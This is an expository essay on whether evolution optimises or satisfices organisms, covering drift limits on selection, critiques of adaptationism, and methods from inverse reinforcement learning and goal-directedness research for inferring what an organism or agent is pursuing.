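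This happened without the bacteria coming close to starvation. Ibarra and colleagues regularly moved a small sample of each population to fresh food while the cells were still growing. A cell's growth rate did not affect its chance of being sampled, but faster-growing cells had more descendants to sample. For example, a strain that doubles every 80 minutes goes through 18 doublings in a day, while one that doubles every 90 minutes goes through 16, so the faster strain ends the day with four times as many descendants per cell. Competition can therefore remove fitness slack even when food is abundant, at least if conditions stay the same for hundreds of generations.

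Later experiments did not always match the model. In 2013 Harcombe and colleagues examined ten populations of *E. coli* that had evolved on glucose for 50,000 generations, and found that their metabolism had moved slightly away from the predicted optimum. Seven populations that had evolved on lactate, a poorer food, for 900 generations had moved towards it. The glucose populations had started close to the optimum, so they had little to gain by moving closer.

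The bacteria grew faster mainly because they took up food faster, not because they used it more efficiently. Suppose one strain takes up 10 units of food an hour and grows by 5% per unit, while another takes up 14 units and grows by 4% per unit. The first uses food more efficiently, but the second will take over because it grows by 56% an hour instead of 50%. A model that fixes the uptake rate and maximises metabolic efficiency will rank the second strain below the first.

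Wiser and colleagues reported in 2013 that the fitness of the populations on glucose was also still rising after 50,000 generations. The gains were getting smaller, but a curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levelled off. Selection can therefore leave room for improvement after tens of thousands of generations, even in a simple and nearly constant environment.

### Gains too small for selection

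Chance also affects which organisms leave descendants. If two kinds of organism differ very little in expected reproductive success, chance matters more than the difference. Suppose that a population has *N* members, each with one copy of a gene, and that a new mutation multiplies its carrier's expected number of offspring by 1 + *s*. According to a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, the probability that the mutation eventually spreads to the whole population is

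*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*))/(1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

A mutation with no effect has a probability of 1/*N*. The table compares other mutations with it in a population of 10,000.

| Effect of the mutation on offspring | Chance of taking over, relative to a mutation with no effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1% more | 20 times |
| 0.01% more | 2.3 times |
| 0.001% more | 1.1 times |
| 0.001% fewer | 0.9 times |
| 0.01% fewer | 0.3 times |
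| 0.1% fewer | 1 in 24 million |

Selection is effective against a disadvantage of 0.1%, but has little effect on advantages or disadvantages of 0.001%. It becomes effective at around 1/*N*, which is 0.01% here. Chance has more influence in real populations than in idealised ones of the same size, for example because a few individuals may have most of the offspring. Biologists therefore replace *N* in the exponent with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one.

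The biologist Michael Lynch calls the resulting limit the drift barrier. As selection improves a trait, the gains still possible shrink until they are no larger than about 1/*N*. Most mutations that affect a well-adapted trait make it worse, and at that point slightly harmful ones spread often enough to cancel any further progress. In support, Lynch and others have found that species with larger effective populations tend to copy their DNA more accurately. These species also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that population size is the cause.

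Suppose that an organism one unit away from a trait's optimum has 1% fewer offspring, and that the loss grows with the square of the distance. In a population of size *N*, the loss reaches 1/*N* at a distance of 10/√*N*. Selection can then bring a population of 10,000 to within about 0.1 units of the optimum, and one of 100 million to within about 0.001.

Fitness slack depends on which losses of reproductive success count as noticeable, and the drift barrier puts the threshold for natural selection at about 1/*N*. The small bird that expected to have twice the energy it needed at dusk would run a risk of about 3 in 100,000 if it chose the wrong food source on a hundred nights in its life. If its reproductive success fell in proportion, selection could hardly correct the mistake in a population of 10,000 but could in a population of a million.

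### Peaks that look flat

Researchers can miss selection much stronger than this. In 2014 Haller and Hendry simulated a population under constant selection for an intermediate value of a trait and sampled it as a field biologist would, but they rarely detected the selection. Once the population had adapted, most of its members were so close to the optimum that their survival hardly differed. Deaths unrelated to the trait hid the remaining differences, and the samples were usually too small to reveal them.

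For example, suppose that half of the birds with the best beak size survive the year, and that survival falls off along a bell curve whose standard deviation is five times that of beak size in the population. Among birds whose beaks are two standard deviations from the best size, 46% survive. A biologist would need to follow about 2,600 birds of each beak size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Yet it is a relative disadvantage of nearly 8%, which is far above the drift barrier in a population of 10,000.

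Competition can also flatten the peak. If most birds have medium beaks and eat medium seeds, those seeds become scarce, and a bird with an unusual beak faces less competition. In Haller and Hendry's simulations, this effect flattened the top of the peak and sometimes put a dip in it. Competition can therefore make different beaks about equally successful, so a flat peak doesn't show that competition is weak.

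### Variation near an optimum

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Marianne Bauer, William Bialek and colleagues argue that even if there is one best way to build an eye or a nerve circuit, selection often won't make all of them alike. Many biologists have seen such variation between individuals as a reason to doubt that organisms are optimised.

Let *F* be how well some part of an organism performs, and let θ₁, θ₂ and so on be its parameters, such as the positions of cells or the numbers of different proteins. Near the best combination θ\*, performance is approximately

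*F* = *F*max − ½ Σ *H*ᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)(θⱼ − θⱼ\*),

where the sum is over all pairs of parameters and *H* describes how sharply performance falls. The parameters can be regrouped into independent combinations, each with its own stiffness λ. A change of size *z* in a single combination lowers performance by ½λ*z*². A loss of *L* therefore leaves room for a change of √(2*L*/λ).

Suppose one combination has a stiffness of 100 and another a stiffness of 0.01. If a loss of 0.005 is acceptable, the first can change by only 0.01 in either direction, but the second can change by 1. Individuals might differ a hundred times as much in the second combination as in the first and still perform almost equally well.

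Bauer and colleagues found much larger contrasts in a model of three connected nerve cells that produce a feeding rhythm in crabs. Its twenty parameters describe how many channels of each type the cells have. Some combinations of parameters could vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm. An observer who counted the channels in different crabs might find large differences and wrongly conclude that the rhythm was poorly regulated.

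The loose combinations usually involve many parts, so a part can vary in quantity and still be indispensable. In fruit fly embryos, for instance, the products of four genes are enough to specify a cell's position to within about 1% of the embryo's length. This system also has loose combinations, but if one of the genes were missing, adjusting the remaining parameters would not restore the same performance.

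Human eyes and insect eyes differ in how much disorder they can tolerate. The light-sensitive cells in a human retina are packed fairly irregularly, while the lenses of an insect's compound eye form an almost perfect lattice. Bauer and colleagues calculated how much information about a scene 1,141 receptors would gather if they were arranged in a regular lattice or scattered at random over the same area. The lattice gathered more information than every random arrangement, but only slightly more, over a range of noise levels that matched those of human cone cells in moderate daylight.

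In an insect's eye, each receptor has its own lens, and the distance between neighbouring receptors equals the width of a lens. If the receptors were irregularly spaced, some lenses would be too large and others too small, and lens size strongly affects how blurred the image is. Irregular spacing would therefore harm an insect's vision much more than it harms a human's. The two kinds of eye fit the prediction that traits should vary more where variation does less harm.

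This comparison is better evidence for optimisation than the irregular human retina alone. If a random arrangement gathers nearly as much information as the best one, a retina can be close to optimal even if selection never acted on the positions of its cells. The comparison also covers only two kinds of eye, which differ in how they develop. Researchers could test the idea further by predicting how much variation other organs should tolerate, and then measuring it.

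Bauer and colleagues also calculated how much variation to expect. They assume that parameters vary as widely as they can for a given average performance. The probability of each set of parameter values is then proportional to e^(*F*/*T*), where *F* is performance and a small *T* means strong pressure to perform well. With *K* parameters, average performance is *KT*/2 below the maximum, however stiff or loose the combinations of parameters are. This is because a loose combination varies more, until it lowers average performance as much as a stiff one.

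Drift can produce the same pattern. By Kimura's formula, a mutation with a small advantage *s* is about e^(2*Ns*) times as likely to take over as the mutation that reverses it. If both mutations occur equally often, a population spends e^(2*Ns*) times as long with the advantageous mutation as without it. This matches Bauer and colleagues' formula if *F* is the logarithm of fitness and *T* is 1/(2*N*). A population of 10,000 with 20 parameters would then average about 0.05% below its maximum fitness.

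Biologists who hold that organisms are only "good enough" would also expect wide variation, so variation is poor evidence for either side. Suppose that a satisficing organism accepts any combination of its 20 parameters that reduces its fitness by at most 1%, and picks one at random. Only about 1 in 1,000 of the acceptable combinations reduce fitness by less than 0.5%, because far more combinations are slightly off in many parameters than close to the optimum in all of them. The organism would lose 0.91% of its fitness on average, about 18 times the loss from drift in the previous example, but its parameters would vary only about four times as widely.

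Researchers could therefore tell the two apart more easily by measuring performance than by measuring variation, but they would need to know the maximum possible performance and which kind of performance matters for fitness. The same approach could apply to behaviour. Bauer and colleagues cite an exhaustive search of strategies for simple foraging tasks, which found many that differed considerably but performed almost equally well, so two animals that forage differently might both be close to the optimum.

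### The dispute over adaptationism

In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. They argued that biologists too often divide an organism into separate traits and explain each as the best solution to some problem. If the explanation fails, the biologists look for another problem the trait might solve, or call the trait a compromise between competing demands. Gould and Lewontin compared traits explained this way to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces left where arches meet under a dome. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them. A trait can likewise be a by-product of growth or ancestry, or it can have spread by chance.

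John Maynard Smith defended optimality models on different grounds in 1978, and again with Geoffrey Parker in 1990. On their view, a biologist who tests such a model assumes optimisation rather than testing it, and tests their own ideas about which options the animal has, what selection favours and how the trait is inherited. If a bird does not forage as predicted, the biologist should conclude that one of those ideas was wrong.

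This makes optimality models useful for finding out what limits an animal, but weaker as evidence that the animal is optimised, because a successful prediction can't count for much if a failed one never counts against optimisation. Gould and Lewontin's criticism is strongest where a biologist revises a model until it fits and then treats the fit as confirmation. It applies much less to the glycerol experiment, in which Ibarra and colleagues kept the model's prediction fixed and gave the bacteria time to reach it. Biologists can rarely do the same with birds or mammals.

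Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), proposing that evolution satisfices. In their account, selection removes whatever is incompatible with survival and reproduction but does not otherwise constrain what organisms are like. Many different bodies and behaviours can meet this requirement, and history determines which of them we see.

Varela and colleagues' proposal resembles viability theory, which also separates what is possible from what is not without ranking the possibilities. That boundary can be sharp for survival, but how much reproduction is enough depends on the competitors. The animals that left 1% fewer offspring could survive and reproduce, and they still disappeared. The proposal is therefore most plausible where differences in reproductive success are below the drift barrier, or where conditions change too often for small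 advantages to add up.

### Changes that pay only later

Weak competition can also allow improvements that strong competition would prevent. In *Studies On Slack*, Scott Alexander imagines a planet of animals without eyes. An eye needs three parts, which must evolve in order and are useless until all three are present. Each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food. An animal with a complete eye would outcompete the others, but if competition were perfectly intense, the first animal with one part would lose to those with none.

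By Kimura's formula, if the first part of the eye reduces an animal's expected number of offspring by 1%, it has practically no chance of spreading through a population of 10,000. In an isolated valley with 100 animals, it is about a third as likely to take over as a mutation with no effect. The second part could then spread in the same way, and once the third appeared, selection would favour the complete eye. Alexander mentions other situations that could relax competition, such as the recolonisation of empty land after a disaster.

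His argument needs a qualification, because a very large population can evolve a complete eye even if competition never relaxes. Suppose there are a billion animals and each mutation occurs in one birth in a million. Mutation then keeps producing animals with the first part as fast as competition removes them, and about 100,000 are alive at any time. Every ten generations or so, one of their offspring also gets the second part. Its line of descent will probably die out after producing about 50 animals, any of whose young might get the third part. On these numbers, a complete eye appears about once every 200,000 generations.

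Competition can remove slack even when it is valuable for the species. In another of Alexander's examples, extremely rare solar flares kill every animal without a magnetic shield, but a shield raises an animal's energy needs by 1%. If that means 1% fewer offspring, animals without shields can go from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population in about 1,390 generations. Reserves can be worth keeping against a bad winter that comes every few decades, but selection between individuals will not maintain protection against a disaster that comes once in 100,000 generations.

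Alexander concludes that slack is a problem of group selection. A species whose members competed less intensely might evolve better eyes, but any individual that held back would leave fewer descendants than its neighbours. He thinks groups can solve this problem if shared rules bind their members and those rules can evolve. The cells of a body, for instance, share a set of genes that includes defences against cancer.

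Selection between groups can keep groups small without making individuals have fewer young. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists divided insects into groups, destroyed groups that grew too large and gave better conditions to those that stayed small. They hoped the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, each insect still produced as many young as before, and the groups stayed small because the insects evolved to eat one another's young.

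## When behaviour supports an optimiser model

The scientists who repeatedly destroyed the larger groups of insects did not expect the insects to eat one another's young. After seeing this, they could easily have named a quantity that the behaviour maximised. An observer can do the same for any behaviour, so an optimisation model's fit to an organism's behaviour is not yet evidence that the model is good.

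### Functions that fit every behaviour

One way to fit any behaviour is to give each action one point if the organism took it and none if it didn't. By this standard, an animal that starves next to food has done as well as it could. Another way is to give every action the same reward, such as zero, which makes any behaviour optimal because no alternative scores higher.

These functions are a practical problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for working out from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the problem degeneracy, meaning that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) set out the mathematics. Let *R* list the reward in each state. Let *P*\* hold the probabilities of moving between states when the agent behaves as observed,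 and *P*ₐ the same probabilities when it takes action *a* instead. The observed behaviour is optimal if, for every action *a*,

(*P*\* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*\*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

where *I* is the identity matrix and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The part after the first bracket is the long-run value of each state, so the condition means that no other action would lead to better states on average. If *R* is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour.

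Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than its alternatives by the widest margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method, calls some of the other candidate rewards "just silly". An engineer who already knows the task can easily dismiss these, but biologists don't know in advance what a bird's task is.

A utility function can fail to fit an animal's behaviour if the observer restricts what the function may depend on. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes the standard theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. One axiom rules out circular preferences. Suppose an animal leaves patch A for patch B, B for C, and C for A. No function of the patches alone can fit this behaviour, because each patch would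 have to be worth more than itself. But a function does fit if the observer lets a patch's value also depend on where the animal has just been. The observer therefore has to fix the restriction before seeing the behaviour.

### Three aims, one behaviour at the edge

The organism in the mathematical model burns 10 kJ an hour and can change its intake by at most 2 kJ/h each hour. Suppose three such organisms have an intake of 4 kJ/h. All put survival first, but their other aims differ. The effort saver leaves its intake alone for as long as it can. The grower raises its intake as fast as it can. The explorer tries out new feeding places, so each hour it is equally likely to raise or lower its intake by 2 kJ/h. The table shows their reserves and intakes an hour later.

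| Organism | Starting with 9 kJ | Starting with 30 kJ |
|---|---|---|
| Effort saver | 4 kJ left, intake 6 | 24 kJ left, intake 4 |
| Grower | 4 kJ left, intake 6 | 25 kJ left, intake 6 |
| Explorer | 4 kJ left, intake 6 | 25 kJ left, intake 6, or 23 kJ left, intake 2 |

With 9 kJ, the organisms are at the edge of survival and behave identically for three hours, until their intake reaches 10. An observer could infer from those three hours that the organisms must not run out of energy and how fast they can respond, but not what else they were after. In the fourth hour, the effort saver holds its intake at 10 while the grower keeps raising its own. The explorer can't lower its intake yet because it has no reserve, so an observer may need another hour or more to distinguish it from the grower.

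With 30 kJ, the effort saver behaves differently from the others within the first hour. The explorer behaves like the grower half the time, but it has only a 1 in 32 chance of raising its intake five hours in a row.

Even so, the effort saver's behaviour has more than one explanation. It does nothing for three and a half hours, then raises its intake at the full rate when it has 9 kJ left. An organism with a fixed habit of responding at 9 kJ would do the same. Cold weather could distinguish the two. If the cold raises expenditure to 12 kJ an hour, an organism with an intake of 4 kJ an hour needs 16 kJ to recover. An effort saver that takes account of the cold starts to respond at 16 kJ, after an hour and three quarters. The organism with the fixed habit waits until it has 9 kJ and runs out of energy about 80 minutes later.

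Behaviour in the interior can therefore reveal an aim, but only if the organism keeps pursuing that aim when circumstances change. Similarly, if the grower still raises its intake as fast as it can once it is fully grown, growth was probably not its aim.

### Survival as a penalty

The three organisms each have an aim and a limit, but an observer can fold the limit into the aim by counting death as a large loss. Engineers often do this when they train a robot to avoid accidents, and Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out when it is legitimate. Let *G* be the total reward from a course of action, *t* the time at which it leads to failure, and τ a measure of how far ahead the agent looks. Instead of maximising *G* among the courses that never fail, the agent maximises

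*G* − *p*e^(−*t*/τ)

among all courses, where *p* is the penalty and the last term is zero if failure never comes. Massiani and colleagues proved that there is always some finite penalty above which the two problems have the same solutions. The proof assumes that chance plays no part and that there is an upper limit on how long a doomed system can last.

In one of their examples, a robot loses 1 point per unit of time on a shelf, gains 1 per unit while it falls, and breaks when it hits the floor. It can also reach a safe spot at the far end of the shelf, where it neither gains nor loses points. If the fall lasts one unit of time and τ is 1, the penalty for breaking has to exceed about 4.4 points to keep the robot from driving off the edge. If the fall lasts three units, the penalty has to exceed 39, because the robot gives little weight to a penalty so far ahead.

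Once the penalty is large enough, making it larger changes nothing for an agent that starts inside the viability kernel. A robot with a penalty of 5 and one with a penalty of 5 million take the same route along the shelf, so an observer couldn't tell from their behaviour which robot had which penalty.

Massiani and colleagues also consider an agent that gets no reward, only a penalty for failing. Any penalty above zero makes such an agent avoid failure whenever it can. An organism of this kind with 9 kJ and an intake of 4 would have to raise its intake at the full rate. With 30 kJ, all survivable plans would be equally good, so the model would predict its choice among them no better than a reward of zero does. An observer can thus describe any organism that stays alive as maximising something, but the description predicts its behaviour only where survival already determines it.

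Limits and penalties can stop being equivalent when an agent accepts some risk. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent that is tempted by an action that leads to failure, under a rule that allows a small risk. Its best policy is to take the action 10% of the time. If the rule were replaced by a penalty for failure, the agent would always take the action when the penalty was below 10 and never when it was above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency is equally good, including ones that break the rule.

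Real animals accept risks all the time, which makes the penalty easier to measure. An observer who didn't know the prospects of the penguin in the earlier example could estimate the penalty from when it left its egg. If another day on the egg was worth 0.05 chicks and the penguin left once that day would raise its risk of death by 1.7 percentage points, it behaved as if dying meant losing three chicks. An observer can estimate this only for an animal that has a real choice between safety and something else.

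### When skill and beliefs are unknown

The calculation for the penguin assumes that it leaves at the right time given its aims. If it judges risk badly, the figure of three chicks is wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious this problem is. It describes an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

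The grower, for example, could be a competent organism that aims to grow. It could equally aim to shrink and always pick the worst available means. Or it could have no aim and raise its intake by reflex. Watching it in more environments doesn't help, because each account predicts the same behaviour everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account would not rule out the absurd ones, which are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program for "no aim, and this behaviour" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account also has to specify what the agent wants and, separately, how it goes wrong. The account with the opposite aim and the opposite planner is about as complex as the realistic one. Program length depends on the programming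 language, so somebody could design a language that made the realistic account shortest, but that would build the answer into the language.

An observer can infer more about an agent's reward by knowing how the agent makes decisions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that an agent chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the actions' value in a known way. The observer can then work out the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent in sufficiently different environments, or when it gives the future two different weights. New environments are therefore informative only if the observer also assumes something about the agent's skill. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone, but a biologist can get some of them elsewhere, for instance by studying how an animal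 senses its own fat.

Even an agent that makes the best use of what it knows can be unpredictable if the observer doesn't know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In its records, the first treatment works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, and blood pressure also plays a role. The AI must then treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. On one theory of the disease that fits the records, the second treatment now works for 80% of these patients and the first for 20%. On another theory that fits the records equally well, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which theory it has adopted.

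The effort saver could fail the cold-weather test for the same reason. If it responded at 9 kJ and died, it might have had a fixed habit, or it might have been saving effort without detecting that it was burning more energy. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can still rule out some future choices, and more easily if the new conditions were already common in the data. An observer would learn more by first letting the organism experience several cold spells with plenty of food.

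### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the question into one of degree. They score a goal by how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. To allow for imperfect agents, they assume that an action *a* with utility *U*(*a*) has a probability proportional to e^(*βU*(*a*)), much as biologists do when they assume that animals rarely make expensive errors. If there are *n* possible actions, the score for a single decision is

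the largest average of log *P*ᵦ(*a*) − log(1/*n*) for any value of *β*,

where *P*ᵦ(*a*) is the predicted probability of the action that the agent takes. For example, a mouse that can go left or right and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

Suppose each of the three organisms chooses to change its intake by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 kJ/h over the next hour. The highest possible score on the measure is then log 5, or 1.61. The table gives the scores for three possible goals, all of which put survival first.

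| Goal besides survival | Any of the three, with 9 kJ | Effort saver, 30 kJ | Grower, 30 kJ | Explorer, 30 kJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest intake | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Least change in intake | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At the edge, every organism gets the highest score for every goal. In the interior, survival alone scores zero because it predicts nothing, while scores for the other goals differ between organisms. Two scores are 0.92 even though the grower and the explorer change their intake as much as they can, because the measure also gives a goal a high score if the agent reliably does the opposite. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases.

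An organism with a reserve of 8 kJ and an intake of 4 kJ will die whatever it does, so the score for survival alone is zero again. As the reserve falls from 30 kJ to 9 kJ and then to 8 kJ, this score rises from zero to its maximum and drops back to zero, even if the organism follows the same rule throughout.

Deaths can also inflate the score near the limit of survival. If organisms with 9 kJ choose among the five actions at random, one in five survives. Scoring only the survivors gives the maximum of 1.61, but scoring the whole group gives zero.

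MacDermott and colleagues found that an easier goal had the same effect in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the target from one square to four and computed the best behaviour for each size. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because more routes led there and success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. When they let a program search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and the program could treat that part as the goal. Similarly, an organism that scores zero for survival when it is away from the limits of survival may be pursuing a narrower goal that nobody has thought of.

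This measure still has the problem that some functions fit any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the goal may depend on the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score, so the observer has to decide beforehand which outcomes could count as goals. Computing the score also requires trying out other behaviours in the same environment, so a record of what the organism did is not enough.

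Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They imagine a mouse seeking cheese in a maze that has none, where wandering at random is as good as any other route. The same is true of a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. These cases resemble the organisms with 30 kJ and 8 kJ, whose survival does not depend on their next choice. But they count against the measure only if a score of zero means that the agent has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and behaviour in these cases can provide no such evidence.

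Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is harder to answer. They ask whether a mouse that goes for cheese wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An observer can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for other food, but some finer distinction always remains untested. The organism with 9 kJ might be trying to avoid death or to keep its reserve above zero for the next three hours, and both goals get the highest score. The result therefore depends partly on which goals the observer lists, although each listed goal's score is still a matter of fact.

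Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way to a target square in a grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored the grid, or swapped start and target. When they added a key, the model picked it up in every run where a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17% of runs without a door. An observer who had seen only the grids with a door could have concluded that collecting keys was a goal in its own right. The model still seemed to be slightly drawn to the key, since 75% of its wrong moves in the grids without a door went towards it. As with the three organisms, this preference showed only when the model did not need the key.

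Arghal and colleagues note that poor performance is also ambiguous, since an agent that fails may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. They therefore also examined the model's internal workings, and were able to extract a rough map of its position and the target's, which broadly matched its moves.

### Satisficing and the cost of search

Some economists and philosophers think that satisficing is just optimising with the time and energy spent searching taken into account. Suppose an animal has found a feeding place that yields 12 kJ over the next hour, and leaves other places unexplored. It may have stopped because the place met its standard of 10 kJ, or because looking further wasn't worth the energy. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that the next place yields 3 kJ more, and getting there uses 1 kJ, then moving on gains 0.6 kJ on average, which is less than the 1 kJ it uses.

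Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, replies that these are different rules for when to stop, even if they sometimes stop at the same point. The satisficer needs to know only whether the option it has found is good enough, while the optimiser needs to know how likely it is to find something better, how much better it would be, and how much energy the search would use. The rules can also lead to different choices when circumstances change. If the next place were so close that getting there used only 0.2 kJ, the optimiser would move on and the satisficer would stay.

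Schmidtz adds that finding the best stopping point takes a search of its own. In his example, a shopper who wants to know exactly when to stop comparing brands of toothpaste might need information that isn't worth gathering for such a small purchase. If the objector answers that a rough estimate will do, Schmidtz replies that settling for one is satisficing.

This reply works better for shoppers than for animals whose rules evolved. If selection has set an animal's standard at 10 kJ because higher standards led to too much travelling, the animal satisfices but an optimisation model still predicts its behaviour, so the two descriptions are compatible. Biologists can test whether selection has set the standard this way, for example by checking whether populations have lower standards where food is farther apart.

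Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes sense only as a means to making one's life as a whole go better, because it saves effort for other things. A person selling a house may take the first good offer, but a seller with simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000, who prefers the larger one, has no reason to take the smaller. This suggests another test for animals. If an animal can see two good feeding places at the same distance and still often picks the poorer one, the effort of searching can't explain its choice, although it may be unable to tell which is better.

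### Grounds for preferring an optimiser model

Because optimisation models are so flexible, people who use them can easily look mainly for cases that fit, decide what an organism was maximising after seeing what it did, or mistake a successful prediction for an explanation. For example, light passing from air into water takes a path that is quicker than any neighbouring path, and physicists can use this principle to predict how it bends. The way waves travel and combine accounts for the same result without supposing that light compares paths.

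A model with few adjustable parts is less likely to fit by accident. Suppose an observer records which of five actions an organism takes at each of ten reserve levels. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible patterns. A model that assigns a separate value to every action at every level can fit all of them, so fitting the observed pattern is not evidence for the model. A model with a single threshold that can take ten positions fits at most ten patterns, so its chance of fitting a randomly chosen pattern is at most about one in a million.

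The model should also predict behaviour in conditions that were not used to build it, with the quantity it maximises unchanged. The *E. coli* model passed this test when bacteria on glycerol evolved to the growth rate it had predicted. The sea anemone model is weaker here because the rising cost of barbs was fitted to the behaviour of one of the two species.

Finally, the optimiser model should explain behaviour better than a model without optimisation. For the juncos, memory errors explained their choices at 19 °C about as well as the energy budget rule did, and only the experiment at 1 °C favoured the rule. Researchers have to choose conditions in which the models predict different behaviour. Such conditions are rarely found near the limits of survival, where a simple reflex can produce the same behaviour as every optimiser that puts survival first.

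## Attributing goals to organisms

A bird that feeds hard because it is about to starve may have the goal of staying alive, or it may just have a reflex that usually keeps it alive. Philosophers and biologists disagree about how the two differ. Some attribute goals to an organism based on what keeps it alive, and others based on the pattern of its behaviour. Sceptics think biologists don't need to attribute goals to most organisms.

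Two useful test cases are the small bird with 14 kJ of fat and two hours of light left, which must feed intensively to survive the night, and a young meerkat play-fighting after a good meal. Well-fed meerkats play more, but nobody has shown what they gain from it.

### What keeps an organism alive

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio base goals on the way an organism maintains itself. A cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, and these parts keep the cell in a condition to make more of them. On this organisational account, as Fulda describes it in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the goal of an activity is its contribution to keeping the whole cell going. This standard comes from the cell itself, because the cell would not exist without such activities. A thermostat also regulates temperature, but an engineer or user chose the target, and the thermostat lasts just as long if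 the room gets cold.

The account fits the hungry bird well, since the bird will die if it does not feed. But Fulda objects that animals have many goals they can fail to reach without dying, such as catching an insect or cooling the body slightly. If survival is the only standard, a bird with 36 kJ of fat that misses an insect has not failed at anything.

Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert offer a partial answer in *Norm-establishing and norm-following in autonomous agency*. They divide the living states of a model cell into those from which it will live if its surroundings stay the same, and "precarious" states from which it will die unless its surroundings change. For the precarious states, they work out what change in conditions would bring the cell back to safety, which they call the normative field. The cell follows the norm if its behaviour tends to change its conditions in that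 direction, for example by taking it towards more food.

Suppose an animal burns 10 kJ an hour in a place that yields only 4 kJ an hour. If it stays there, it will die in an hour and a half with a reserve of 9 kJ, or in 15 hours with a reserve of 90 kJ. Both states are precarious, and in both the field points towards places that yield at least 10 kJ an hour. The norm therefore applies long before the animal reaches the limit of survival, and an animal with 90 kJ can break it for hours and still recover. But if the place yields enough even for an animal that spends part of the day playing, no change is necessary and the field is zero, so a meerkat that plays there neither follows nor breaks a norm.

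The standard of survival can also apply to things that are not organisms. Martin Hanczyc and colleagues made oil droplets that move through water towards more alkaline conditions, where the reaction that drives them runs faster. A droplet's movement prolongs the process that moves it, although droplets have no evolutionary history. The droplet does not make its own parts, so the organisational account can exclude it.

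López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, call a system goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable, but an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. A bird that feeds whenever its fat is low would be goal-directed. A bird that feeds more on clear winter afternoons, because clear nights are colder, might also be an agent. But an inherited reflex to clear skies would produce the same behaviour, so an experimenter would have to find out what happens inside the bird to tell the two apart.

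### Information that matters for survival

In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert used survival to define which information is meaningful to a system. In the engineer's sense, any two things that vary together carry information about each other, so the temperature of a pebble carries information about the weather. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count such information as meaningful only if the system needs it to go on existing. To find out, they imagine scrambling the correlation between the system and its surroundings and comparing what happens with and without it:

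value of the information = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled),

where *V* measures how well the system has maintained itself after a chosen period. In their main version, *V* is the negative of the system's entropy, so it is high while the system stays within a narrow range of orderly states. The chance of being alive is a simpler substitute.

Suppose a bird remembers which of two bushes has berries and which has red leaves, and the two facts are unrelated. If the bird has enough energy for only one visit, its memory of the berries raises its chance of survival from 50% to 100%. Scrambling its memory of the leaves makes no difference. The bird therefore has two bits of information about the bushes, one of which is meaningful. If it has enough energy to visit both bushes, it survives with or without its memory, and neither bit is meaningful.

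This is an odd use of the word "meaningful", since a well-fed bird may still fly straight to the berries because it remembers them. The value of that memory also depends on the period over which survival is measured. Over a whole winter, wasted trips might add up, so remembering the berries might save the bird's life. Over a century, the value falls to zero because the bird dies either way. A meerkat's perception of its playmate's next move probably has no value over an afternoon. It might over a year, but only if play affects survival.

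### Agency as sensitivity

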